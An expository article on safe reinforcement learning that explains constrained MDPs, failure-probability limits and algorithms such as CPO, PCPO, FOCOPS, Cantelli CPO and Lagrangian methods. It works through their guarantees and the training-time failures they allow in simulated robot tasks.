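# Safe reinforcement learning with failure-probability critics: how the methods work and how often they fail during training

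## Failures during learning and how a limit on them is written

Safe reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning concerned with agents that learn by trial and error where some errors do damage. The usual example is a robot learning to walk. Its controller starts out unable to balance, tries movements, and keeps the ones that carry the robot forward, and the robot falls along the way. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a four-legged robot that learns to run as fast as possible, crashes, and is then too damaged to attempt anything else. Such a crash does no damage in a simulator, but on hardware it can end the experiment, and a robot that works near people can hurt someone.

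Here, a failure is an event the agent must avoid, such as a fall or a dropped object. The environment reports 1 if the event has happened and 0 if it has not. Training-time failures are those that happen while the agent is still learning, not those of the finished controller. An ordinary algorithm with no safety measures can produce many of them. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) reports results for DrQ-v2, a standard algorithm that learns from camera images and whose objective did not include staying off the grass, which counted as unsafe. The agent spent roughly 50,000 steps on grass before its score reached the maximum.

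Researchers have tried several ways to reduce such numbers. Some methods restrict how much the controller may change from one update to the next, or penalise unsafe behaviour and adjust the penalty during training. Others block individual actions, end an attempt early, or hand control to a second controller when the first risks failure. All of them need a limit on how much failure is acceptable, which can be written in more than one way.

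### Basic terms

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At each time step the agent observes a state s (for the robot, its joint angles and the speed of its body) and chooses an action a (the torque at each joint). It receives a reward r, a number that is higher when the step served the task better. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A policy π is the rule the agent uses to pick actions, and is now usually a neural network. An episode is one attempt at the task, from a starting state until a time limit or an event that ends it. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1.

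The value function V(s) is the expected discounted sum of rewards from state s onward if the agent follows its policy. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the same sum for an agent that takes action a first and follows its policy from then on. Their difference, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is the advantage, and it is positive when a is better than what the policy does on average in that state. A critic is a learned approximation of V or Q, usually a second network trained alongside the policy. Critics mostly learn from the Bellman equation:

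Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[ Q(s′, a′) ]

Here E is the average over random outcomes, s′ is the next state, and a′ is the action the policy chooses there. The equation splits a long sum into one observed reward and an estimate of the sum from the next step on, so a critic can learn from single steps without waiting for the episode to finish.

On-policy methods learn only from data just collected by the current policy, and discard it after the update. Off-policy methods store old experience and reuse it. This difference matters here because the agent has to fall to produce data about a fall, and an off-policy method can learn from that data more than once.

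### The constrained Markov decision process

In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei recommend keeping the safety requirement separate from the task and stating it as a limit, rather than subtracting a penalty from the reward when the robot falls. They object to the penalty on two grounds. First, nobody can work out beforehand which penalty corresponds to a requirement such as "at most one fall in a hundred attempts". If the penalty is too low, the agent learns to fall, and if it is too high, the agent may learn nothing. Second, even if a fixed penalty produces a careful robot by the end of training, it puts no requirement on the robot during training.

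The standard framework for that is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, studied a single controller with several objectives, which minimises one cost while it keeps others under stated limits. Altman's examples include delays, losses and throughput. In the reinforcement-learning version the agent maximises reward, and the environment charges a separate number, the cost c, for unsafe states or actions:

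maximise J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

subject to J_C(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

The averages are over random starting states, random transitions and the policy's randomness. A person chooses the limit d. The cost may have its own discount factor, and a factor of 1 means no discounting.

The cost sum has the same form as the reward sum, so it has its own value function, Q-function, advantage and Bellman equation. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) gives this similarity as a reason for the formulation's popularity. Algorithm designers can reuse most of their existing methods and add a mechanism that enforces the limit, such as a Lagrange multiplier (an adjustable weight on cost) or a trust region that keeps each policy close to the previous one.

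### Expected cost against the probability of failure

The limit in a CMDP applies to an average. For a robot that breaks when it falls, the more natural requirement is a limit on how often an episode contains any failure at all:

P(at least one failure in the episode) ≤ δ

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) stress in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a limit on expected cumulative cost is not equivalent to a limit on failure probability. Suppose each step with a violation has a cost of 1, with no discounting, and episodes continue after a violation. One policy commits no violations in 99% of episodes and 100 violations in each of the remaining 1%. Another commits exactly one violation in every episode. Both have an expected cost of 1 (0.01 × 100 = 1 × 1), so a CMDP with d = 1 accepts both, although their failure probabilities are 1% and 100%. Chen and Paternain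 (2024) make the same criticism in general terms in *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning*, noting that a cumulative limit can tolerate violations in all trajectories as long as the amount stays under the threshold.

Which of the two policies is worse depends on what a violation is. The owner may care about the total number of violations if each is a scrape against a wall, and the expected cost measures that. But if a violation is a fall that breaks the robot, a second one in the same episode hardly matters.

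The two limits coincide under three conditions: the cost is 0 or 1, there is no discounting, and the episode ends at the first failure. The total cost of an episode is then 1 if it contains a failure and 0 otherwise, so its expected value, J_C(π), is the probability of failure, and d can be read as δ. Ending the episode at the first failure also distinguishes the two policies above, whose expected costs become 0.01 and 1. Bharadhwaj and colleagues set up their problem this way, with episodes that end at a failure and a limit that is at least 0 and less than 1. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) equates expected cumulative cost with failure probability for 0/1 costs in general, but the two are equal only if cost stops accruing after the first failure.

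Discounting also breaks the equality, because it makes the expected cost understate the probability of failure. If γ = 0.99 and a robot falls at step 500 of every episode, its discounted cost is 0.99^500, or about 0.0066. A designer who sets the limit at 0.01 and reads it as "one fall in a hundred episodes" would accept this robot even though it always falls. Critics that predict failure usually discount, so their output is better read as a probability that gives less weight to late failures.

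When episodes continue after a failure, the probability of at least one violation is still never larger than the expected number of violations. Wachi and colleagues derive this from Boole's inequality, by which the probability that any of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. An undiscounted limit of δ on the expected count therefore guarantees a failure probability of at most δ, but it can be stricter than necessary. The policy with 100 violations in 1% of episodes meets a 1% limit on failure probability, yet its expected count is 1, a hundred times the substitute limit of 0.01. Chen and Paternain accordingly note that the best return is lower under the substitute than under the probability limit itself.

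They also explain that people accept the expected number of failures as a substitute for the failure probability because it is easier to learn. To learn directly from the probability limit, an algorithm has to judge each action by whether the whole episode stayed safe, which is a very noisy signal when episodes are long. The expected count splits into single steps, so a critic can learn it from the Bellman equation with much less noise. Ending the episode at the first failure makes the expected count equal to the failure probability, so a failure-probability critic can learn it the same way, as a Q-function for a cost that can occur only once.

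Neither limit rules out an individual catastrophic failure. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues) criticizes CMDPs because they can permit rare catastrophic failures as long as the average stays within budget, and it instead requires a failure probability of exactly zero. The conditions for achieving this are discussed below.

### Three things that go by the name "safe"

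Training produces thousands of policies, and a limit on a policy does not specify which of them must meet it. Papers use "safe" for at least three different achievements.

The weakest form of the limit requires only that the final policy meet it. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) write in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that many CMDP algorithms offer only this and may break the limit during training. This is enough for a robot that trains in a simulator and is deployed afterwards, provided the simulator is accurate.

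Under a stricter definition, every intermediate policy must meet the limit. Vignola and colleagues write this as J_C(πₙ) ≤ d for every episode n, where πₙ is the policy the agent runs in that episode. Mestres and colleagues prove an approximate version. If the first policy is safe, then with high probability the later ones exceed the limit by at most a margin that depends on the bias of the estimates and the number of trial runs used for each update. This probability falls as the number of updates grows, and Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their robot experiments do not meet all the assumptions of the proof.

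The remaining sense is that the total number of failures in training is small. The robot's owner pays for these failures, and the other two senses do not determine how many there are. Imagine 10,000 training episodes and a limit of 5% on the failure probability. If every policy in a run is exactly at the limit, the run meets the strict requirement throughout and has 500 falls on average. If the robot instead falls in each of the first 200 episodes and never again, the run far exceeds the limit at the start but has only 200 falls. A third run could have 9,000 falls and still end with a policy that never falls.

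Ray and colleagues measure the final policy's expected cost separately from the cost of training. They measure the latter by the cost rate, which is the sum of all costs in training divided by the number of steps. Multiplying it by the average episode length gives the average cost of a training episode, which can be compared with the limit d. They acknowledge that the cost rate is imperfect. A run that swings between very safe and very unsafe policies can have the same cost rate as a steady one, and a much longer run can have a low cost rate despite a bad start. When failures cause damage, I think the number of failures over a stated number of steps is harder to dispute, though it only compares runs of equal length.

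Proofs of safety are scarcer than good experimental results. Wachi and colleagues tabulate which algorithms have a theoretical guarantee of safety, either during training or after convergence. Their table lists neither guarantee for constrained policy optimisation, the common Lagrangian methods, Conservative Safety Critics or Recovery RL. The entry for Conservative Safety Critics is debatable, because Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove a bound on the failure probability after each update, which holds with high probability and includes error terms. But a bound on each policy concerns the second sense of "safe", and a long enough series of policies that each satisfy it can still produce many failures.

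### Why the count cannot be zero

If the agent starts with no model of the robot, no demonstrations and no list of dangerous states, its only information about danger is the 0 or 1 it receives after each step. Bharadhwaj and colleagues state that zero failures is then impossible in purely online training, where all the data come from the agent's own attempts.

An agent that learns which actions are unsafe only from the failure signal may avoid falling by luck, but it cannot be sure of zero failures and also learn to run. Suppose two environments are identical except that in one of them a certain action, such as leaning far forward at speed, makes the robot fall. Until the agent tries that action, it observes the same things in both environments and so behaves the same way in both. If it would ever try the action in the harmless environment, it will also try it in the harmful one and fall.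 The agent could refuse every action it has not tried, but at the first step it has not tried any, including standing still. If it already knows that standing still is safe, that knowledge did not come from the failure signal.

*Trial without Error* (2017) similarly states that an agent without a model or prior knowledge learns to avoid a catastrophic action only after trying that action or a similar one. The remedies it discusses all use outside knowledge. A human overseer can block bad actions, demonstrations can provide a safe starting policy, and training in a simulator can let crashes happen there instead of on the real machine.

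Guaranteeing safety from the first episode requires prior knowledge of the environment. Vignola and colleagues call the problem ill-posed without it, because no policy can be certified as safe if the environment could behave in any way at all. They assume an approximate model with a known bound on its error, and at least one policy that stays below the limit by some margin in every environment consistent with that model and bound. Oh and colleagues report zero violations during training in their simulated tests. Their theorem assumes that every episode starts in a state from which the agent can avoid failure forever, and that a perfect safety filter overrides an action exactly when it would take the agent out of that set of states. Building such a filter requires knowing in advance which actions are unsafe, so their result is consistent with the need for prior knowledge.

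Even without that knowledge, the failures need not go on forever. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021) proves that a learner with a binary damage signal can identify all unsafe actions in finite expected time. That time may still include far more failures than a robot can survive, particularly if the agent has to learn about each state and action separately. The words "similar one" in the qualification above matter here, because a network trained on a fall on one slope may predict a fall on the next slope before the robot has tried it. A safety critic is a learned function of this kind that estimates the probability of future failure after an action in a given state. It still needs examples of failure to learn from, but the designer has some choice over whether those happen on the real robot or in an earlier phase of training where a fall does no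 harm.

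## Constrained policy optimisation (CPO)

It is hard to keep every intermediate policy within a limit, because measuring a policy's cost directly means running it, and the robot may fall in the process. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) instead predict the new policy's cost from data that the old policy collected. Their algorithm, CPO, keeps each update small enough that the prediction should stay roughly accurate. They present it as the first general-purpose policy search method for constrained problems that guarantees near-constraint satisfaction at every update. The guarantee limits how far each new policy can exceed the constraint, but this bound is very loose at typical settings.

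### Predicting a new policy's cost from old data

The derivation starts from an exact identity by Kakade and Langford (2002). For an old policy π and a new policy π′,

J(π′) − J(π) = 1/(1 − γ) · E[ A(s, a) ], with s from ρ′ and a from π′

Here A is the advantage under the old policy, and ρ′ is the distribution of states that the new policy visits, with a state t steps into the episode weighted by γᵗ. The new policy's gain is therefore the total advantage of its actions in the states it visits. The same identity holds for cost, with the cost advantage A_C in place of A.

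The agent cannot use this identity directly, because it has no data on the states the new policy will visit. CPO therefore replaces ρ′ with ρ, the distribution of states the old policy visited. The actions are not a problem, since the algorithm can reweight each recorded action by π′(a|s)/π(a|s), the ratio of its probabilities under the two policies. This gives a surrogate objective and a surrogate cost:

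L(π′) = E[ A(s, a) ], with s from ρ and a from π′

L_C(π′) = J_C(π) + 1/(1 − γ) · E[ A_C(s, a) ], with s from ρ and a from π′

The surrogates are accurate for very small changes in the policy, but become inaccurate when the new policy reaches states that the old one rarely visited. For example, if a robot has only walked slowly, its data contain little about falls at high speed, so a new policy that runs may have a much higher cost than L_C predicts.

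Achiam and colleagues bound this error:

J_C(π′) ≤ L_C(π′) + 2γ·ε_C/(1 − γ)² · E[ D_TV(s) ], with s from ρ

D_TV(s) is the total variation distance between the two policies in state s, which is half the sum of |π′(a|s) − π(a|s)| over all actions. ε_C is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the average cost advantage of the new policy's actions. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from adding up costs over many steps. The other appears because a small change in actions leads to different states, and further changes in action there add to the difference. The bound uses the average difference between the policies over visited states, which an algorithm can estimate from samples, whereas earlier bounds of this kind used the largest difference in any state.

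### The trust region and the worst case

An update that maximised the matching lower bound on reward, while keeping this upper bound on cost at or below the limit d, would never reduce the return and never break the limit, provided the first policy met it. But when γ is close to 1 the error terms are so large that the policy would hardly move. CPO drops them and limits the size of the change instead:

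maximise L(π′) subject to L_C(π′) ≤ d and E[ D_KL(s) ] ≤ δ, with s from ρ

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is zero when they are identical. The policies that satisfy the last condition form the trust region. In this section, δ is the size of that region, not a limit on failure probability.

Pinsker's inequality states that the total variation distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. Inside the trust region its average is therefore at most √(δ/2). Substituting this into the bound above gives the paper's Proposition 2:

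J_C(πₖ₊₁) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε_C / (1 − γ)²

Here πₖ₊₁ is the policy after update k, d is the limit on discounted cost, and γ is the discount factor. As before, ε_C is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage, measured under the old policy πₖ. The excess does not accumulate across updates, because the bound starts from d each time rather than from the previous policy's cost.

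With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the extra term is 0.1414 × 0.99 / 0.0001 × ε_C, or about 1,400·ε_C. If the cost is 1 for a fall that ends the episode, J_C is a discounted probability of failure and cannot exceed 1, so the bound gives no information unless ε_C is below about 0.0007. This means that, in every state, one step under the new policy must change the probability of a later fall by no more than 0.07 percentage points. To guarantee an excess of at most one percentage point, ε_C would have to be below about 0.000007.

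Real updates can easily be larger than that. A δ of 0.01 allows an average total variation distance of up to about 0.07. If, in some precarious state, the new policy moves 7% of its probability from actions that keep the robot upright to actions that make it fall at once, ε_C is at least 0.07 and the extra term is at least 98. Achiam and colleagues used γ = 0.995 in their experiments, which raises the multiplier from 1,400 to about 5,600. Shrinking the trust region reduces the multiplier slowly, in proportion to the square root of δ, although ε_C also tends to shrink as the policies get closer.

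The proposition also assumes that the algorithm solves the update exactly and knows the expectations in it. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) notes that the bound leaves out errors in estimating advantages and costs from a finite number of episodes. "Near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration" is therefore best read as a description of what CPO usually does in experiments, where the average cost of successive policies stays close to d but is sometimes above it.

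Even if CPO always satisfied its constraint, it would limit only the rate of failures. In the paper's Point-Gather task, the limit is 0.1 bombs per episode, episodes last at most 15 steps, and each update uses 50,000 steps of new data. A policy exactly at the limit would hit roughly 330 bombs while collecting the data for one update.

### Computing the step

A policy network has thousands of parameters, so CPO solves a simplified version of the problem. Let x be the change in the parameters, g the gradient of the surrogate objective and b the gradient of the surrogate cost. Let c = J_C(πₖ) − d be the amount by which the current policy exceeds the limit (negative if there is room to spare). CPO approximates the objective and the cost as linear in x and the KL divergence as quadratic, with a matrix H of second derivatives known as the Fisher information matrix:

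maximise gᵀx subject to c + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½·xᵀHx ≤ δ

Geometrically, the trust region is an ellipsoid around the current parameters, and the cost constraint is a plane that may cut through it. CPO searches for the best point in the ellipsoid on the permitted side of the plane.

It finds this point through the dual problem, which has only two unknowns: a multiplier λ for the trust region and a multiplier ν for the cost. Once these are known, the step is

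x = (1/λ) · H⁻¹(g − ν·b)

With a single cost, both multipliers have an explicit formula. CPO computes ν afresh at every update, whereas Lagrangian methods adjust it gradually. Inverting H would take too much computation, so CPO approximates the products H⁻¹g and H⁻¹b with the conjugate gradient method, an iterative way of solving linear equations.

Whether the constraint matters depends on how far away the plane is. Writing s for bᵀH⁻¹b, the nearest point of the plane lies at a KL divergence of c²/(2s). If that exceeds δ and the current policy is within the limit, every step in the trust region is acceptable and CPO simply improves the reward. If it exceeds δ and the current policy is over the limit, no step in the trust region is acceptable. CPO then ignores the reward and makes a recovery update, which reduces the cost as fast as the trust region allows:

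x = −√(2δ/s) · H⁻¹b

In both cases, and when the plane cuts the trust region, CPO finishes with a backtracking line search. It shortens the proposed step, if necessary, until the surrogate cost and the KL divergence are within their limits when estimated from the samples without the linear and quadratic simplifications. The line search catches errors due to these simplifications, but it uses only the data already collected, so it cannot detect dangers in states the robot has not visited.

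Achiam and colleagues add a safety margin to the cost that CPO constrains. At each step, they increase the cost by the probability that the agent will enter an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps. A small neural network, retrained at every iteration, predicts this probability. It resembles the safety critics discussed below but predicts over a shorter horizon, and CPO uses it only to adjust the cost, not to block actions.

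### The locomotion experiments

The paper's experiments used three simulated agents: a point mass, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid. In the Circle task, the agent earned reward for running around a large circle, with a radius of 15 for the point mass and 10 for the others, and incurred a cost of 1 for each step outside a strip extending 2.5 or 3 units either side of the centre. In the Gather task, it earned 10 points for each apple and incurred a cost of 1 for each bomb. Achiam and colleagues trained all three agents on Circle but only the point mass and ant on Gather. The cost limits in Circle were 5 for the point mass and 10 for the ant and humanoid, and those in Gather were 0.1 for the point mass and 0.2 for the ant. They ran five seeds for the point mass and ten for the other agents.

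The baselines were TRPO (trust region policy optimisation, the unconstrained algorithm that CPO extends), TRPO with a fixed penalty, and a primal-dual method that learns the weight on cost. TRPO exceeded the limits in these tasks, which confirmed that the constraint and the reward conflicted. CPO kept the constrained cost close to the limit in all five tasks, and almost exactly at it for the point mass. The primal-dual method usually met the limit by the end of training but not throughout. On Ant-Circle, its cost stayed near the limit until the ant learned to run, at around iteration 350, and then spiked because the weight could not rise fast enough. Starting with a weight of 1,000 prevented violations for the point mass but could substantially reduce its reward.

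Results with a fixed penalty were very sensitive to its size. On Ant-Circle, agents trained with a penalty coefficient of 1 maximised reward but incurred a very high constraint cost, while agents trained with a coefficient of 5 avoided the cost but never learned to earn any reward.

These results support the claim that CPO controls an average cost, with some qualifications. Except in Point-Gather, the main comparison measures the enlarged cost, because the algorithms constrained that cost. In a separate test on the real cost, CPO without the safety margin was still close to the limit, and adding the margin generally improved adherence. None of the five costs includes falls. In Ant-Gather, a fall ends the episode and takes 10 points off the reward, so the constraint did not cover the event most likely to damage a real robot.

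### Why CPO can fail early in training

The first policy has random parameters and may already exceed the limit. If it exceeds the limit by too much for one trust-region step to correct, CPO makes recovery updates, and the robot has to collect a whole batch of data with an unsafe policy before each one. Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020), in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, criticise these updates because they can slow progress. When the violation is small, the trust region often still contains steps that satisfy the constraint, so they go too far in writing that CPO's problem becomes infeasible whenever the current policy violates the constraint.

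Sampling error matters most when failures are rare. A batch in Ant-Circle contains 100,000 steps, or 200 full-length episodes. If a policy failed in 1% of episodes, a batch would contain two failures on average, but about 13% of batches would contain none, making the policy look perfectly safe. The estimates can also be too high. For the ant and the humanoid, Achiam and colleagues had to give less weight to distant costs when estimating the cost advantage, because otherwise the algorithm greatly overestimated the size of the cost gradient and took unsafe steps.

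Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, list two sources of error in CPO besides sampling, namely the linear and quadratic simplifications and the conjugate gradient method's approximate inverse of H. They argue that these errors often lead to updates that break the limit, and that recovering from such updates wastes samples and does not always work well.

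### Projection and first-order updates

Yang and colleagues' method, PCPO, updates the policy in two steps. It first takes a TRPO step that improves the reward without accounting for the cost. If the resulting policy breaks the linearised cost constraint, PCPO then projects it onto the nearest policy that satisfies the constraint. This projection always has a solution because it may leave the trust region.

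Leaving the trust region weakens PCPO's guarantee. PCPO has the same worst-case bound as CPO when the policy meets the limit, but when the policy exceeds it, δ in the bound becomes δ + c²/(2s). The added term is the KL divergence needed to get back to the constraint, so the bound loosens as the violation grows.

Yang and colleagues tested PCPO on Circle, Gather and two traffic-control tasks, and reported on average more than 3.5 times less constraint violation and about 15% more reward than earlier methods. For the point mass, PCPO had 66 times less violation than CPO in Circle and 15 times less in Gather for the same improvement in reward. But they ran only five seeds per task, and they set δ to 0.0001 for every algorithm, a hundredth of the value in the original CPO experiments. The length of CPO's recovery step is proportional to √δ, so its recovery steps were a tenth as long, while PCPO's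 projection had no such restriction. The smaller δ may therefore explain some of the gap. Zhang and colleagues interpreted the same results as showing no consistent advantage over CPO.

Their own method, FOCOPS, removes the simplifications and the matrix inverse. It first ignores the fact that the policy is a neural network and asks which of all possible policies would solve CPO's problem. If the current policy meets the limit, the answer has a simple form:

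π*(a|s) = πₖ(a|s)/Z(s) · exp( (A(s, a) − ν·A_C(s, a)) / λ )

Z(s) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Actions with a high reward advantage become more likely, and actions with a high cost advantage become less likely. FOCOPS then trains the network towards π* by ordinary gradient descent. In practice it keeps λ fixed. It raises ν when the measured cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below, instead of recalculating ν at every step as CPO does. This brings FOCOPS closer to the Lagrangian methods, and *CSPO* (2026), a later paper on constrained policy optimisation, accordingly classes it as a first-order primal-dual update.

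Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on six simulated robots with a speed limit, using ten seeds. FOCOPS earned more reward than CPO on all six, for instance 1,830 against 1,406 for the ant and 2,486 against 1,040 for a two-legged walker. However, CPO's average final cost was below the limit in every task, while FOCOPS slightly exceeded the limit in two (152.4 against a limit of 152.0, and 25.3 against 24.5). CPO's caution had reduced its reward. Lagrangian methods also earned more than CPO in several of these tasks, as Ray and colleagues had found before.

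In the second of those two tasks, a simulated swimmer started above its cost limit, where the formula for π* has no formal justification. The rising ν brought its cost down after a number of updates. The method can therefore recover from an infeasible start, but the robot keeps violating the limit until ν is large enough.

### Limits on single steps and on bad episodes

PCPO and FOCOPS keep CPO's limit on average cost, so both can accept a policy whose violations are concentrated in a few very bad episodes. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (ASCPO; Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead limits the highest cost at any single step of an episode. ASCPO includes the highest cost so far in the state and counts only the amount by which a step exceeds it. These increments sum to the episode's maximum cost, so the tools for bounding sums still apply.

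ASCPO requires that the mean of the maximum plus k times its variance stay below the limit, with k chosen by the designer, because limiting the mean alone would still allow occasional high values. Zhao and colleagues prove that the maximum then stays below the limit with probability at least 1 − 1/(k²ψ + 1), where ψ is the smallest variance the maximum has under any policy. They report that ASCPO, which doesn't use a model of the environment, handles such constraints much better than existing methods on simulated robots.

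For a 0/1 failure signal, the maximum is 1 if the episode contains a failure and 0 otherwise, so its mean equals the failure probability, even if the episode continues after a failure. But the confidence formula gives only a weak guarantee when failures are rare. A policy that fails in 1% of episodes has a variance of 0.0099, so ψ can be at most 0.0099, and k = 10 guarantees a probability of only about 50%.

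Cantelli CPO, which Tangri and Calliess now call Canary, targets the total cost of an episode. It requires that the probability of a total above d be at most some small q. A direct approach would charge a cost of 1 for each episode above d and run CPO on that, but when such episodes are rare the estimates are very noisy. Tangri and Calliess instead use Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the probability of a value far above the mean for any distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The requirement holds if

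(1/q − 1) · σ² ≤ (d − μ)² and μ ≤ d

For q = 0.02, the mean cost must be at least seven standard deviations below the limit. The algorithm adds the cost accumulated so far to the state so that it can write the squared total cost as a sum over steps and estimate the variance with CPO's surrogates. The rest of the algorithm follows CPO, with a trust region, linear and quadratic approximations, and a line search. If no step satisfies both conditions, the algorithm reduces the violation of the variance condition while keeping the predicted mean within the limit. If no step can bring the predicted mean within the limit, it reduces the mean first.

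Tangri and Calliess used q = 0.02 and 30 seeds in three simulated environments. The costs were battery use by a walking ant (EcoAnt), entering hazards on the way to a goal (PointGoal), and visits to icy tiles on a small grid (IcyLake). The plain CPO baseline used the 0/1 cost just described. Another baseline, CVaR-CPO, limits the average cost of the worst 2% of episodes. The probabilities and rewards below are averages over the second half of training.

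| Environment | Method | Episodes above the cost limit | Seeds within the 2% threshold | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | Cantelli CPO | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
| EcoAnt | CVaR-CPO | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
| EcoAnt | CPO | 3.0% | 0% | 203 |
| PointGoal | Cantelli CPO | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| PointGoal | CVaR-CPO | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| PointGoal | CPO | 6.0% | 0% | 12.1 |
| IcyLake | Cantelli CPO | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |
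| IcyLake | CVaR-CPO | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |
| IcyLake | CPO | 4.1% | 7% | 0.96 |

CPO's violation probability was 1.5 to 3 times the permitted level, so "near-constraint satisfaction" can still mean exceeding the limit by a large factor when the limit applies to a rare event. Of these three methods, Cantelli CPO had the lowest violation probability in every case, but also the lowest reward. The figures leave out the first half of training, when an inexperienced agent is likely to do the most damage.

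Cantelli CPO was safe in these runs largely because Cantelli's inequality is loose. In EcoAnt and PointGoal, every seed settled at a policy that broke the variance condition. The condition requires mean cost to be at least seven standard deviations below the limit, but the typical gap was 6.1 in EcoAnt and 5.0 in PointGoal. Still, few episodes exceeded the limit, because the real cost distributions were milder than the worst case the inequality allows for. Tangri and Calliess also prove a worst-case bound for each update, but it contains the same factor 1/(1 − γ)² as CPO's bound, where γ is now the discount factor for cost. They did not discount cost in the experiments, so γ was 1 and the bound has no finite value there.

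The method's stability advantage also depends on frequent costs. Battery use produces some cost at every step, so every episode helps to estimate the mean and variance. If the only cost is a cost of 1 for a fall that ends the episode, most episodes of a fairly safe policy have a total cost of zero. According to Tangri and Calliess's analysis, the noise in the estimates then depends on how often any cost occurs, which for a fall is the failure probability. Cantelli CPO would therefore need about as many falls to learn as CPO with a 0/1 cost.

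## Lagrangian methods: a penalty whose size is learned

Unlike CPO, Lagrangian methods carry the weight on cost over from one update to the next. They raise it when the measured cost is above the limit and lower it when the cost is below. This takes only a small addition to an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) calls the approach perhaps the most commonly used one for constrained problems. The approach's weakness is that the weight responds to violations that have already happened.

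### From a limit to a penalty

The constrained problem is to maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d. Its Lagrangian combines the two in one expression:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ · (J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

The number λ is the Lagrange multiplier. It sets how much reward the agent should give up to avoid one unit of cost, so at λ = 2 the agent should give up two units.

Suppose an opponent sees the policy and then picks λ to make L as small as possible. If the policy meets the limit, the bracket is zero or negative, so the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, and L equals the reward J. If the policy exceeds the limit, the opponent can make L arbitrarily low by raising λ. The best policy against this opponent is therefore the one with the highest reward among those that meet the limit, which is the solution to the original problem.

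Lagrangian methods reverse the order. They fix λ, look for the policy that maximises L, and then look for the λ at which this maximum is lowest. This is the dual problem, and its advantage is that the search for a policy becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. If reward and cost have the same discount factor,

L(π, λ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ (r(sₜ, aₜ) − λ·c(sₜ, aₜ)) ] + λ·d

The last term doesn't depend on the policy, so any standard algorithm can maximise L by using r − λc as its reward. In practice the two searches alternate in small steps. With θ for the parameters of the policy,

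θ ← θ + η · ∇[ J(π) − λ·J_C(π) ]

λ ← max(0, λ + K · (J_C(π) − d))

The step sizes η and K control how fast each one moves. The second line is gradient descent on L, because the derivative of L with respect to λ is −(J_C(π) − d).

### Why the cost overshoots and oscillates

Suppose the limit is 25 units of cost per episode, the latest batch of episodes averaged 35, and K is 0.01. The multiplier then rises by 0.01 × (35 − 25) = 0.1. If it started at 0 and must reach 2 before the agent gives up its unsafe behaviour, this takes 20 updates at an average cost of 35, and every batch in the meantime is over the limit.

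The problem continues after λ reaches 2 because the policy also needs time to change. In a simple model, each policy update lowers the cost by λ − 2, so the cost rises when λ is below 2. Suppose λ starts at 2 and the cost starts at 35, perhaps because the robot has just learned a faster gait.

| Updates | Cost per episode | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 2.0 |
| 16 | 24 | 3.0 |
| 31 | 15 | 2.0 |
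| 47 | 25 | 1.0 |
| 62 | 35 | 1.9 |

The multiplier rises as long as the cost is above the limit, so it peaks when the cost gets back to 25. By then the penalty is too large, and the robot becomes more cautious than it needs to be. The multiplier falls in response until it is too low, and the cost climbs back to 35. The average cost over the cycle is 25, which satisfies the limit, but about half of the policies in the cycle violate it.

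Real training has noise and some damping, so the swings are less regular and may die out. But Stooke and colleagues observed this pattern in a simulated four-legged robot, with the multiplier a quarter of a cycle behind the cost. They found oscillation or overshoot in most of the environments they tried. The primal-dual baseline's cost spike on Ant-Circle had the same cause.

### Reward Constrained Policy Optimization

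*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) adapted the method to limits that are not discounted sums, such as a limit on the average torque in a robot's motors. A critic cannot learn such an average directly from the Bellman equation. The paper's algorithm, RCPO, therefore trains the critic and the policy on the discounted penalised reward r − λc, but updates the penalty weight λ using the original constraint, measured on whole episodes.

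In RCPO, the critic learns fastest, the policy more slowly, and the multiplier slowest of all. The convergence proof needs this separation so that the policy can be treated as fixed while the critic learns, and the multiplier as fixed while the policy learns. Tessler and colleagues prove that RCPO converges with probability 1 to a policy that meets the constraint, provided that every local minimum of the discounted penalty also meets it. In other words, whenever a policy breaks the limit, some small change to it must reduce the penalty. They give the torque limit as a plausible case, since a robot that applies no torque meets it. Where the condition fails, training may settle on a policy that breaks the limit. The theorem also does not guarantee the best reward.

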